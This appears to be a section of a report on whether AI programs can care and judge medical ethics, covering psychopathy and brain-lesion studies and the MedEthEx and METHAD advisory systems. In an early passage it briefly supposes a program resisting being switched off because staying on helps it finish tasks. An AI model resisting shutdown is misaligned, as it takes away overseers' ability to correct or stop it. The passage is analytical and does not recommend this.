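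McDowell argued that any moral code will sometimes strike its author as wrong. Spivak's example suggests that people notice this because they wanted something the code was meant to help achieve, and they can see when it no longer helps. Caring may therefore matter less for having a ranking than for keeping it right when circumstances change.

However, caring does not guarantee a good ranking. Spivak grants that caring is not the same as goodness, since Hitler also cared about his aims. In a milder medical case, a surgeon may care deeply that his patients live and want to override any patient who refuses treatment.

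### What "care" can mean

In the arguments so far, "care" has meant having a stake in how things turn out, feeling concern, being steadily motivated by someone's good, or looking after someone. These often go together in a good nurse, but a person can have some without the others. A father stranded abroad may be deeply worried about his daughter and unable to do anything for her. A nurse at the end of a double shift may turn a patient every two hours to prevent bedsores and feel nothing but tiredness.

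Haugeland's argument depends mainly on whether a program can have a stake in events, meaning that they can go well or badly for it. Present-day programs give no clear sign of this. Resistance to being switched off would not prove that a program has a stake, because it can complete almost any task better if it keeps running. The evidence would be stronger if a program protected some condition of its own, independently of the goals people had given it, and that condition guided what else it paid attention to.

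It is often undesirable for a doctor to have a personal stake in a particular case. Hospitals worry, for example, about doctors who own shares in a drug company or want to operate on their own children. Haugeland's argument requires only that someone for whom nothing could ever go wrong would not understand what it means for things to go wrong for a patient.

Feeling concern is harder to detect. A language model can write that it is worried about a patient, but it learned from text by people who were often worried, so it could produce the sentence whether or not it felt anything. Its denials are poor evidence for the same reason. People have similar bodies and nervous systems, which gives them some reason to believe each other's reports. To judge a program's reports, researchers would need a theory of which physical processes produce feelings, and they have not agreed on one. There is no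 good reason to think current programs feel concern, but no existing test could rule it out.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt connected caring more closely with the will than with feeling. Someone who cares about a thing guides her conduct by it over time and is vulnerable to loss if it is harmed. She can keep caring even when she feels very little. Spivak similarly describes caring about a patient as seeing a possibility for him, such as a return to his own home, and remaining faithful to it while measurements and plans change.

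Spivak thinks present-day computers lack this kind of care. They can pursue a goal through setbacks if someone sets it for them, but he finds that language models do poor work unless he keeps watching them, and that they resume an unfinished project only when he tells them to. This is one person's experience, and better programs could need less supervision without caring any more.

A better test would put a program in charge of a simulated patient and give it a measure of his recovery that later stops matching his condition, in a way the program had not been warned about. Researchers would then see whether it found the problem, told someone and changed its plan. Merely asking a language model about the heartbeat device would prove little, because the description already reveals the problem.

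Spivak thinks a program would have to do more than pass this test. The patient's decline would have to bother it, and treating the patient would have to be the easiest way for it to stop being bothered. Otherwise it might learn to ignore the signal. He does not know how to specify such a state, but he bets that somebody will eventually build a machine that cares.

Care ethics starts from practices such as looking after someone, and it treats dependence and relationships as central to morality. The American philosopher Nel Noddings, one of its founders, stressed attention to the other person's needs and thought a caring relation incomplete until that person responds to the care. The political theorist Joan Tronto named four elements of care, which Meacham and Studley list in *Care is in the Air* as attentiveness, responsibility, competence and responsiveness.

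Programs already do some of the work of caring. A monitor that detects falling oxygen and alerts a nurse is attentive in a narrow way, and competent at that task. An observer can check attentiveness, competence and responsiveness without knowing anything about the program's inner life. Responsibility is harder to observe, because it seems to require someone who can answer for what went wrong.

The argument about ranking relies most on care in Frankfurt's sense. Feelings change too quickly to keep a set of priorities in order, and someone can look after a patient competently by following a list she has never questioned. A lasting commitment to the patient's good keeps the nurse checking whether the list fits him.

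### Arguments about medicine

Medical writers give different reasons for thinking that programs cannot care, and not all of these reasons bear on whether programs can judge. DeVita, in *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, argues that moral knowledge comes from experience of other people. He imagines a motorway pile-up that sends a hospital more casualties than its staff can treat. The doctors go back and forth between the facts and what they owe each patient, revising their decisions as the situation changes. DeVita thinks people learn to do this by living and working with others, and that no amount of data about past choices and outcomes could replace that experience.

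He also claims that the mixture of facts and moral considerations is too complex to compute. That claim is weak. He says he does not know what data structures could represent a doctor's knowledge, skills and commitments, but this does not show that none could. Emergency departments use simple triage scales partly because doctors cannot handle the full complexity either.

DeVita's point about experience is more persuasive. A language model may have trained on thousands of accounts of telling a mother that her son has died, but it has never had to tell one. Doctors rely on second-hand knowledge too. A male obstetrician, for example, has never given birth. DeVita could answer that the obstetrician has at least been frightened and in pain, so he has some related experience to draw on. It remains uncertain whether the missing experience would change a program's verdicts or only how it reaches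 them.

DeVita cites lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide and a killing. He takes them as evidence that such systems cannot respond to what matters morally in a conversation. If the accusations are true, the failures were terrible. But he acknowledges that these cases are rare, and a few failures do not prove a general inability. He also uses the philosopher Peter Railton's account of affect as a capacity to combine information with evaluation and to redirect thinking when a challenge appears. This account defines affect by what it does, so it leaves open whether a machine could have it.

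*Why care resists coding* (2026) describes caring for patients as embodied, morally responsive, and answerable to the patient's vulnerability over time. For example, whether a hand on the shoulder reassures someone depends on consent, the setting and whose hand it is. The article argues that simulated empathy can seem supportive while hiding who is responsible if the program misreads a patient. It also warns that people may come to expect less of care, until they think following the correct procedure is enough.

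A program could fail as a caregiver and still rank treatments well. But caregivers learn things that change the ranking. The man who refuses antibiotics might tell the nurse changing his sheets that he is afraid of what his brother will say if he accepts. A program might learn this too, but only if it talked with him.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow also objects to robot carers because of what they lack. Real Life's *Routine Care* quotes a 2015 paper in which he says that machines have no "interiority", meaning roughly an inner life. In a passage that Meacham and Studley quote, he and Linda Sparrow concede that people may feel cared for by a robot, but they attribute most of the resulting happiness to mistaken beliefs about what the robot is like. Their objection would stand even if the robot made every decision correctly, and a patient might prefer a machine that did not simulate affection.

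### Caring as a pattern of behaviour

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing thought and action. If caring is such a state, a machine would care about a patient once it had the full pattern of thought and action that caring involves. It would notice changes in him, look for what it did not know, persist when its first plan failed, and abandon a measure that no longer reflected what was good for him. Defenders of the care argument often allow for this possibility. Epoché Magazine suggests that computers might one day give a damn, and Smith does not claim that only human beings could ever exercise judgment.

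In *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, Christian looks for practical guidance in research on AI alignment, which aims to make systems act as people intend. Spivak thinks this leaves out something important, because a machine can do what people want without wanting anything itself. Lemelin would add that building the pattern one piece at a time repeats the additive mistake.

It is hard to see how this objection would affect medical priorities if a machine had the complete pattern. The machine could detect what a devoted nurse notices, and correct its ranking when she would, yet still lack feelings or a life of its own. That would matter to Sparrow's patient, and perhaps to how people ought to treat the machine, but it would not make the ranking worse. Defenders of the argument therefore do better to doubt that a machine could have the whole pattern without caring. Present-day programs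 have only parts of the pattern, so they do not settle whether a machine could.

Meacham and Studley make the bolder claim that an artificial agent can help create an "environment of care" through its behaviour, without any inner states. They point out that people form caring relationships with each other, and with some animals, without direct access to the other's feelings. They borrow an example from the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty to argue that an angry man's anger is in his shouting and gestures, in the space between him and the other person. They say that care, too, is in movements. A machine would have to respond suitably to signs of vulnerability and give people reason to expect that it would keep doing so.

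They consider the objection that caring involves looking to the future in a way machines cannot, and answer that the expectation of continued attention is enough. Responsibility is harder for them, because it seems to require being open to sanctions, which may mean nothing to an entity with no concern for its own existence. Their easiest solution is to drop responsibility as a requirement and rely on predictable behaviour. This gives up too much, because predictability doesn't make a machine responsible. If an entirely predictable ventilator fails, someone else still has to explain the failure to the family.

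On deception, they observe that nurses also pretend. A nurse may use a soothing voice to calm a child when she isn't calm herself, and suppressing feelings like this contributes to stress and burnout. But a nurse who pretends to be calm usually does want the child to be all right, so the comparison doesn't show that a performance of concern is enough.

People's inner states may still matter even though others cannot see them. Patients cannot see inside a capsule, but they have good reason to care what it contains. Meacham and Studley may be right that a robot could make a ward feel more caring, but that would not settle which patient should get the last bed.

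### Good decisions without concern

Many patients would choose an indifferent surgeon with excellent results over a devoted one who makes mistakes. If a program made better decisions than a caring doctor, its indifference might seem a minor drawback. Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, notes that care robots do not carry the same risks of frustration and burnout as human carers. Similarly, a program deciding between patients would not grow tired of the one who complains most.

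Caring can also make decisions worse. A doctor who is fond of one patient may give him a bed that a stranger needs more. In the antibiotic case, the staff who care most about the man may find it hardest to stop asking him to reconsider. Frankfurt's kind of care, being moved by the man's good, could support either accepting his refusal or pressing him again, depending on whether his good includes living by his faith.

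Defenders can answer that anyone who really cared about the man would care about what matters to him, and so would take his religion seriously. This is plausible, but it makes respect for his choices part of what caring means. Someone still has to decide how to weigh that respect against his survival.

Their better answer is that nobody can tell whether a decision-maker that doesn't care will keep making good decisions. The surgeon's record is evidence about operations like those he has already performed, and his colleagues, his reputation and presumably some interest in his patients' survival give him reasons to keep doing well. A program's record may not predict what it will do when a measure fails in a new way, and Spivak's heartbeat example suggests that the program could fail without detecting a problem. A hospital could have people watch for such failures, but it would then be relying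 on those people's care to correct the program's priorities.

This problem is more serious if recognising what matters requires caring than if ordinary reasoning and enough information would do. Psychologists have some evidence on this from people with psychopathy or certain brain injuries, who may know the accepted moral rules but show little concern for anyone the rules protect.

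## Whether moral judgment depends on caring: evidence from people

If nobody can judge morally without caring, then people who care very little about others should make no moral judgments, or make them badly. Psychologists have been giving such people moral problems for decades. What we can conclude from their answers depends partly on an older philosophical dispute about whether someone can make a moral judgment without feeling at all motivated to act on it.

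### The amoralist

Motivational internalists believe that anyone who makes a genuine moral judgment necessarily has some motivation to act on it. *Normative Judgments Motivation and Evolution* states the view for "ought" judgments generally. On this view, if a nurse judges that it would be wrong to hold the man down and inject the antibiotic, she must feel at least some reluctance to do it, though fear of her superior might still make her go ahead. Externalists deny that the connection is necessary. They think the nurse could sincerely judge the injection wrong and have no motivation to avoid it.

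Internalism requires much less than caring in Frankfurt's sense, which guides a person's conduct over time. The nurse's reluctance might last a second and concern her own conscience more than the man. Still, if internalism is true, a program with no motivation cannot make moral judgments. A functionalist could reply that a program that controls a drip, and never runs it against its own verdict, already has this minimal motivation.

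The usual test case is the amoralist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes this as an apparently rational, strong-willed person who seems to make moral judgments but is utterly indifferent to them. An example would be a doctor who agrees that forced treatment would be wrong and can explain why as well as anyone, but would do it without a qualm if it got him home sooner. Externalists think such a doctor is possible.

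The British philosopher R. M. Hare answered that amoralists use moral words only in inverted commas. When the doctor calls the injection "wrong", he means that other people call it wrong. Michael Smith, an Australian philosopher, defended a similar reply in *The Moral Problem* (1994). He compared the amoralist to a woman blind from birth who names colours using a device that responds to light and lets her feel the result on her skin. She might call every ripe tomato red, but it is at least doubtful that she has mastered the word. Michael Smith allows that people whose practical reasoning has broken down can make moral judgments without feeling motivated. Someone with severe depression, for example, may judge that she ought to help a friend and feel no motivation to do so.

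Michael Smith also argued directly for internalism. Suppose a colleague convinces a doctor that she should stop pressing reluctant patients to accept treatment. If she is a good person, her motivation will change along with her opinion. Smith thought externalists could explain this only by attributing to her a general desire to do whatever is right, from which her concern for patients follows. He called that desire a fetish, because good people care about their patients directly. But a general desire to do right seems respectable in a doctor who is unsure what she owes her patients.

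The comparison with the blind woman fits computers well, since a program that returns correct moral verdicts resembles her device. It also partly supports the programmers, because a device that never mistakes green for red is a good guide to colour even if its users have not mastered colour words.

But the reply makes the premise true by definition. If indifference by itself proves that a person is not judging, no experiment could find someone who judges without caring. Experiments can test the narrower claim that people who care little about others cannot reach the same verdicts as other people, and that claim matters more to a hospital.

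### Psychopaths and the rules of the classroom

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, shallow emotion, a lack of guilt and empathy, and impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Clinicians commonly measure it with a checklist they score from interviews and criminal records.

Much of the early evidence came from a test designed for children. As Levy (2014) explains in *Psychopaths and blame*, children as young as three say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that pulling hair is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Psychologists call the ban on talking a conventional rule and the ban on hair-pulling a moral one. In 1995 the British psychologist James Blair reported that psychopaths given a test of this kind struggled to tell the two kinds of rule apart. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes his participants as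 psychiatric hospital patients in the legal category of psychopathic disorder.

The psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to call every transgression wrong, no matter who permitted it. This is an odd mistake if, as a popular explanation holds, psychopaths do not empathise with victims and so fail to see that suffering is a reason against hurting someone whatever the rules say. Callous people might instead have dismissed hitting as a mere breach of convention. Patients with a diagnosis of psychopathy may have good reason to sound strict, which could explain their answers.

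Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser, in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), add that the scenarios were written for children, and that young people with psychopathic traits err in the opposite direction from adults with these traits, judging most acts permissible. The same lack of emotion does not readily explain why adolescents would be lenient and adults severe.

In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl repeated the test but changed it so that participants could not do well, or look good, by condemning everything. They asked 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, and a comparison group from outside prison, to sort acts into moral and conventional transgressions. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how accurately they sorted the acts, though IQ and some components of psychopathy did. The researchers concluded that the data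 were insufficient to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

An internalist can accept this result, because someone could sort acts as society does while using "wrong" in inverted commas. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of work on moral dilemmas, describes a later study that asked some American online workers whether they personally found an action acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathic traits affected only people's grasp of society's standards, the traits should have been related to the answers in the same way in both groups. The results suggested that people with more of these traits differ in what they themselves accept as well as in how they understand society's standards.

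### Verdicts in dilemmas

Most later studies use sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. In the first dilemma, someone can flip a switch to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, someone can push a heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Most people find flipping the switch more acceptable than pushing the man, although the death toll is the same.

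Cima and colleagues gave 21 dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders from the same Dutch forensic hospital and 35 men without convictions. Seven dilemmas involved impersonal harm, like flipping the switch, and 14 involved personal harm, like pushing the man. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and their judgments did not differ significantly on either kind. A stress test raised levels of the hormone cortisol in the other men but had no significant effect on the psychopaths' levels, which suggests that the psychopaths were emotionally flatter. Cima and colleagues concluded that people can make these judgments without normal emotional processing, and that psychopaths understand right and wrong but do not care.

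Fourteen men are too few to show that psychopaths answer like everyone else. In 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people, the psychopaths approved of it more often on average than the comparison groups, and in four of these dilemmas the gap was 20 to 40 per cent. The answers within each group varied so much that these gaps could be due to chance. Participants also answered a "Would you" question, about what they would choose rather than what they think is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* reports that the two can differ.

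Pooling many studies helps with the problem of small samples. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 27 samples with 4,376 participants who had answered either sacrificial dilemmas or questions about their moral reasoning. The analysis did not include the test of moral and conventional rules. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was 0.14 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.22), so psychopathy accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, so 0.14 may be too high, although the difference between the two groups of studies fell just short of statistical significance.

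A small average effect can hide larger ones that cancel out. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that different components of psychopathy push people's decisions in opposite directions. What should count as a deficit is also debatable. Marshall and colleagues scored a willingness to sacrifice one person for several as unusual, but a utilitarian would score it as correct. Still, psychopathic people do not seem to give this answer for utilitarian reasons. Dolan (2023) reports in *New scientific findings provide a deeper understanding of how psychopathic traits influence moral decisions* that researchers traced it to a greater readiness to break norms and to act, rather than to sensitivity to consequences. Weizenbaum's complaint that computers might reach correct decisions on an unacceptable basis would also apply to these people.

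Other studies measure how much weight people with psychopathic traits give to particular moral concerns. In *Disparities in the moral intuitions of criminal offenders*, Aharoni, Antonenko and Kiehl (2011) asked 222 male offenders how much they supported five moral concerns. Those with higher psychopathy scores gave less support to preventing harm and to fairness. Marshall and colleagues found the same tendency across six studies, with correlations of −0.26 for harm and −0.17 for fairness, though concern for authority and purity was lower too. Someone who gives harm less weight may agree with everybody else when the answer is obvious but disagree when the options have close weighted totals, as accepting the man's refusal and trying again did.

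The standard dilemmas may also fail to test the judgments psychopaths make worst. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy affects judgments about causing fear, and argues that trolley problems test abstract principles that people can apply without responding to anyone's distress. Judgments about causing fear matter in medicine because clinicians are more often tempted to frighten a patient into consenting than to kill one to save others.

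### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Some brain injuries allow a cleaner comparison, because they reduce the emotional responses of people who had a normal upbringing. People need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain near the midline, to generate emotions normally, particularly social emotions such as guilt and embarrassment. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) reports on six patients with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. The patients were unusually willing to endorse a direct and upsetting harm, such as pushing the man, when it would save more people, but their judgments of other moral dilemmas were normal.

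This finding has held up better than Blair's. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* cites nine other papers in which patients with similar lesions, other frontal injuries or a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes showed the same tendency. *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* describes a study that measured sweating, a sign of emotional arousal. Healthy people who sweated more in response to a dilemma were less likely to endorse the harm, while the patients showed no such response before endorsing it.

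Reduced emotion may still be too simple an explanation. *The role of social cognition in decision making* points out that the same kind of patient behaves very differently in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. People with flat emotions should accept a small share, since it is better than nothing, but these patients reject unfair offers more often than other people. The game also involved real money, whereas nobody in the dilemma studies had to do anything.

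Whichever of these explanations is right, most of the patients' moral judgments survived the injury. That is strong evidence against the claim that every moral judgment requires a normal emotional response at the time. It is weaker evidence against the claim that moral judgment requires caring in Frankfurt's sense, because a patient might no longer feel immediate horror at the footbridge case but still have a lasting commitment to his family or to fairness.

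The patients also make one kind of mistake that would not be an improvement under any major moral theory. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage* reports that they tend to judge actions by their outcomes and neglect what the person intended. Someone who judged this way might blame a nurse who gave a fatal dose from a mislabelled vial more than a nurse who tried to poison a patient and failed. A lack of concern might explain this, but the review suggests that the patients have trouble taking account of anything remote from their immediate experience, including other people's intentions. A program that read both nurses' statements would not necessarily have that difficulty.

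### Learning to judge

The patients in Koenigs's study may have relied on moral habits they formed while their emotions were intact, just as a person who goes deaf at fifty can still use the speech they learned while they could hear. Caring could therefore be necessary for learning to make moral judgments, even if it is not necessary for making them later.

Brain injuries in early life offer some evidence on whether moral judgment depends on caring. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Like people injured as adults, they behaved badly towards others and did not respond to correction, but they differed in also reasoning poorly about moral problems, as though they had never properly learned the rules. *The neurobiology of moral sense* likewise reports that early damage to this and neighbouring regions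 interferes with the normal development of moral judgment. But Anderson's study described only two people, and an injury in infancy can also disrupt many kinds of learning that don't depend on concern for others.

Many psychopaths showed little concern for others from an early age. If they nevertheless know right from wrong, then a learner can acquire that knowledge without caring much about others. *Do juvenile offenders have different morals*, an article from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, reports that juvenile offenders with psychopathic traits show a wider range of abnormal moral reasoning than adults do. It suggests that their reasoning may mature with age, or that they may get better at presenting themselves in socially desirable ways. Only the first possibility would mean that moral understanding can develop late and with little help from concern for others.

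In either case their teachers cared. Parents told them not to hurt people because the parents minded when people got hurt. So if moral learning depends on caring, the evidence doesn't show whether the learner has to care or whether it is enough that the people who supply the examples do.

If it is enough that the teachers care, a program trained on human judgments is in a similar position to the psychopath. The ethicists or clinicians who supplied its answers cared about patients, and their concern shaped which cases they treated as alike. The program can learn the pattern in their answers without sharing the concern, much as the blind woman's device can track colours without seeing them. Defenders of this view can accept that somebody had to care for there to be a pattern worth learning. They can add that a program may learn from far more verdicts than any child hears.

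The opposing answer is that even the most callous psychopath has much that a program lacks. Like the obstetrician who has never given birth, he has at least been in pain and afraid, and he probably cares about himself. He can use this to work out what a beating is like for someone else, even if it doesn't move him. Cima and colleagues allow that some emotions may be intact in the psychopaths they studied, and that these may be the ones that matter most for moral understanding. Levy argues that even if psychopaths do know what morality requires, it matters how they learned it. Someone who learned that hurting people is forbidden, without appreciating what it is to be hurt, means less by "harm" than other people do. If that is true of a man who has felt pain, it is presumably more true of a program.

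The experiments don't settle whether moral judgment depends on caring, because no human participant lacks every form of caring and none learned morality from examples alone. They do make it harder to maintain that a judge must feel concern for the person in front of it to reach ordinary verdicts. They may be more useful as a guide to where a judge without concern would go wrong. People with psychopathic traits or prefrontal damage agree with other people about most cases, but differ on cases involving fear, intentions, or how much a direct harm should count against a larger benefit. If a program matched clinicians on easy cases but was never tested on these harder ones, many psychopaths could pass the same test.

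## Programs that learn priorities from ethicists' verdicts

Anderson and colleagues built their program on cases where ethicists agree. These easy cases are a reasonable place to start teaching a program, though a poor final test of it. People who disagree about moral theory often reach the same verdict about a particular patient, and Anderson and colleagues think this happens more in medicine than in other areas of applied ethics. If the verdicts follow a pattern, a program might find it even though the ethicists have never stated it.

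Learning priorities from ethicists' verdicts directly answers the argument that facts and principles give no ranking, because a program can recover the missing priorities from those verdicts. Anderson and colleagues take the method from Rawls, who proposed adjusting general principles and judgments about cases repeatedly to fit each other. They concede that a program can learn only to the extent that the experts agree.

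### Coding a refusal in numbers

Their first program, JEREMY, followed the utilitarian theory of Jeremy Bentham. Users estimated how pleasant each action would be for everyone it affected, on a scale from −2 to 2, and how likely that result was, which the program converted to 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2. The program multiplied the two numbers, so a very pleasant and very likely result scored 1.6, and it chose the action with the highest total. Anderson and colleagues concluded that a machine could follow this theory at least as well as a person, because it calculates strictly and without favouritism. They rejected the theory because it could permit killing one person to save five.

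MedEthEx, their medical adviser, uses several duties instead. It deals only with competent adults who refuse treatment, and it compares the two actions from the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal and trying again. Each action gets a number for each of three duties:

- For non-maleficence, −2 means the action will probably allow severe harm that the staff could have prevented, and +2 means it will probably prevent such harm.
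- For beneficence, −2 means the other action would probably have improved the patient's quality of life a great deal, and +2 means this one will.
- For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the staff believe the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if they do not.

On the first two scales, 1 stands for a smaller harm or benefit and 0 for none. The team trained the program on four cases. The first is the man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons. In the second, a patient refuses a drug for the symptoms of a passing virus because of a false rumour about its safety. In the third, a man with incurable cancer has convinced himself that he is healthy, so he refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months. In the fourth, a man with a large benign growth on his face refuses safe surgery because he has resigned himself to being an outcast, and his doctor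 thinks he is depressed.

| Case | Accept the refusal | Try again | Ethicists' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | −2, −2, +2 | +2, +2, −1 | Accept |
| Drug for viral symptoms | 0, −1, +1 | 0, +1, −1 | Accept |
| Chemotherapy | −1, −1, +1 | +1, +1, −1 | Try again |
| Facial surgery | 0, −2, +1 | 0, +2, −1 | Try again |

The numbers in each cell stand for non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy, in that order.

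### How four verdicts became a principle

MedEthEx has to learn when one action is ethically preferable to another, or "supersedes" it. It works from the differences between the two actions' scores. In the antibiotic case, accepting scores 4 points lower than trying again on both non-maleficence and beneficence, and 3 points higher on autonomy.

The learning method, inductive logic programming, looks for rules that hold for every correct example and for no incorrect one. Anderson and colleagues got their incorrect examples by swapping the actions. If accepting the man's refusal is right, then "trying again supersedes accepting" is false in his case. The program starts from one verdict and loosens the conditions as far as it can without the rule covering an incorrect example. For the antibiotic case, it could drop the conditions on harm and benefit and require only an autonomy difference of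 at least 3, because no incorrect example had a difference that large.

The same procedure produced a rule from each of the other verdicts. An action supersedes its rival if it satisfies any of the four rules.

| Smallest differences allowed | Meaning in this dilemma | Cases added |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy +3 | Accept any fully autonomous refusal | 9 |
| Non-maleficence −1, beneficence −3, autonomy −1 | Accept a less autonomous refusal if this allows no harm and loses at most a modest benefit | 2 |
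| Non-maleficence +1, autonomy −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would allow some harm | 6 |
| Beneficence +3, autonomy −2 | Try again if the refusal is not fully autonomous and accepting it would lose a large benefit | 1 |

The coding allows 18 cases, since there are three levels of harm, three of benefit and two kinds of refusal, and the rules cover all of them. Anderson and colleagues summarise the rules in a single principle that staff should challenge a refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either violate non-maleficence to any degree or severely violate beneficence.

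For the man with the infection, accepting his refusal satisfies the rule about fully autonomous refusals. Trying again satisfies none of the rules, because its autonomy difference is −3 and they all require −2 or better. MedEthEx therefore recommends accepting, however bad the harm. If he had refused because a neighbour told him the tablets were poisoned, accepting would score +1 on autonomy instead of +2. The difference for trying again would then improve to −2, and the threat to his life would be enough for MedEthEx to recommend trying again.

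Nobody typed this principle in, which counts against the claim that a program has only the ranking somebody gave it. But the principle depended heavily on which cases people chose. Without the case of the man with the facial growth, nothing would have taught the program to treat a large lost benefit differently from a modest one. The team also took its verdicts partly from a book by the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and partly from its own ethicist, so the fact that the principle covers all 18 cases does not show that outside ethicists would agree with the program about them.

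The coding also assumes that each duty always counts in the same direction, which Dancy would dispute. He could accept the assumption for every case of this narrow dilemma and still expect it to fail in a wider one.

### Whether weights could have done the same

Anderson and colleagues rule out fixed weights for the duties without giving a proof, but one can be derived from their training cases. The arithmetic below is this report's own.

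Let *n*, *b* and *a* be the weights on non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. Accepting wins in the antibiotic case only if 3*a* > 4*n* + 4*b*, and trying again wins in the chemotherapy case only if *n* + *b* > *a*. Positive weights cannot meet both conditions, because *a* would have to be more than four-thirds of *n* + *b* but less than *n* + *b*. Allowing negative weights does not remove the contradiction. The viral case requires *a* > *b* and the surgery case requires 2*b* > *a*, so *b* and *a* must both be positive. Since *n* + *b* must exceed *a*, it is positive too, and the first two conditions still conflict.

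A small change removes the problem. Non-maleficence gets a weight of 2, beneficence 1 and autonomy 10, and trying again gets an extra 17 points in every case. The totals are then:

| Case | Accept | Try again |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 14 | 13 |
| Drug for viral symptoms | 9 | 8 |
| Chemotherapy | 7 | 10 |
| Facial surgery | 8 | 9 |

The higher total matches the ethicists' verdict each time, and the same numbers give the verdict of the learned principle in all 18 cases.

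The bonus for pressing patients to reconsider mostly corrects the scale. On the original coding, accepting a fully autonomous refusal beats trying again by 3 points of autonomy, and accepting a confused, only partly autonomous one beats it by 2. A weight of 10 turns these leads into 30 and 20, and the bonus reduces them to 13 and 3. The lead for full autonomy is then more than four times the lead for partial autonomy, up from one and a half times on the original coding.

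So Anderson and colleagues are right about their own system. Their "supersedes" relation compares two sets of numbers without regard to which action is which, so it cannot give one of them a bonus. But their cases do not show that moral duties cannot be weighed against each other. A weighted total with one extra number reproduces the whole principle, including the strict priority of a fully autonomous refusal, because the scale for harm stops at 2. The advantage of the learned rules is instead that a nurse can read the principle and object to it, whereas she would learn very little from a bonus of 17 points.

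### METHAD

Many ethical problems in hospitals involve neither a competent patient nor a refusal. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) presents METHAD, an advisory program meant for a wider range of these problems. It recommends for or against a medical intervention, such as starting chemotherapy or continuing ventilation. Unlike MedEthEx, it can therefore recommend treating a patient by force.

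The user enters twenty pieces of information into METHAD. Some concern how much the intervention might lengthen or improve the patient's life, how likely this is, and what would happen without it. Others concern the risks and the patient's willingness to take them. The program determines whose wishes should count from whether the patient can make the decision, whether he left written instructions that fit the situation, and how well any relative speaking for him knows what he wants. If nobody knows his wishes, the program is supposed to use only the expected benefits and harms.

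The answers enter a fuzzy cognitive map, a network whose points, or nodes, stand for things people can name, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of autonomy. METHAD has 21 nodes and 54 connections. A connection's weight fixes how strongly one node affects another and whether it raises or lowers it. The calculation goes like this:

1. Each node multiplies the values it receives by the weights of their connections and adds up the results.
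2. An S-shaped curve converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1.
3. The node passes that number on through its own connections.
4. The network repeats these steps until the numbers settle.
5. The output node gives the recommendation, from 0 (strongly against the intervention) to 1 (strongly in favour).

Suppose, using invented weights, capacity has a value of 1 and a weight of 2, and being an adult has a value of 1 and a weight of 1. The autonomy node's sum is 3, which a standard S-shaped curve converts to about 0.95. If the patient loses capacity, the sum falls to 1 and the node's value to about 0.73. That is still high for someone who can't decide, and the purpose of the training is to find better weights.

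METHAD finds its weights with a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution. It begins with random sets of weights and tests each on the training cases. It then makes new sets by combining weights from the sets whose recommendations come closest to the correct answers, with occasional random changes. The search stops when the results are good enough or no longer improve.

Meier and colleagues chose this kind of network partly because they had few cases. Large neural networks need a great many examples, and their internal parts seldom correspond to anything an ethicist would recognise. In METHAD, the ethicists could suggest which concepts to include and which to connect, and check afterwards whether a weight had the sign they expected.

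### Where the answers came from

A program that detects tumours can learn from images that pathologists have labelled, but Meier and colleagues had no comparable authority on what is right. They chose cases of the kind that clinical ethics committees discuss, and collected 69 from published casebooks. They rejected court judgments, which depend on matters irrelevant to ethics, and public surveys, which they thought could not convey enough detail about each patient. Where a casebook suggested a solution, they used it as the training label. Where it didn't, their institute's ethics team decided what a committee would most likely recommend.

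Meier and Hein (2023), in *Building an Algorithmic Advisory System for Moral Decision Making*, accept that committee decisions are not objectively correct either, but they think the decisions suit an algorithm designed to reproduce the advice committees usually give.

The team trained METHAD on two-thirds of the cases and tested it on the rest. They did this with three different divisions of the cases, training ten versions for each. They counted an output of 0.5 or more as a recommendation to go ahead. METHAD agreed with the labels in 92 per cent of training cases and 75 per cent of test cases. Its outputs differed from the labels by 0.11 on average in training and 0.23 in testing, but the difference varied widely between kinds of case.

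| Kind of case | Number | Agreement in training | Agreement in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
| Beginning of life | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |

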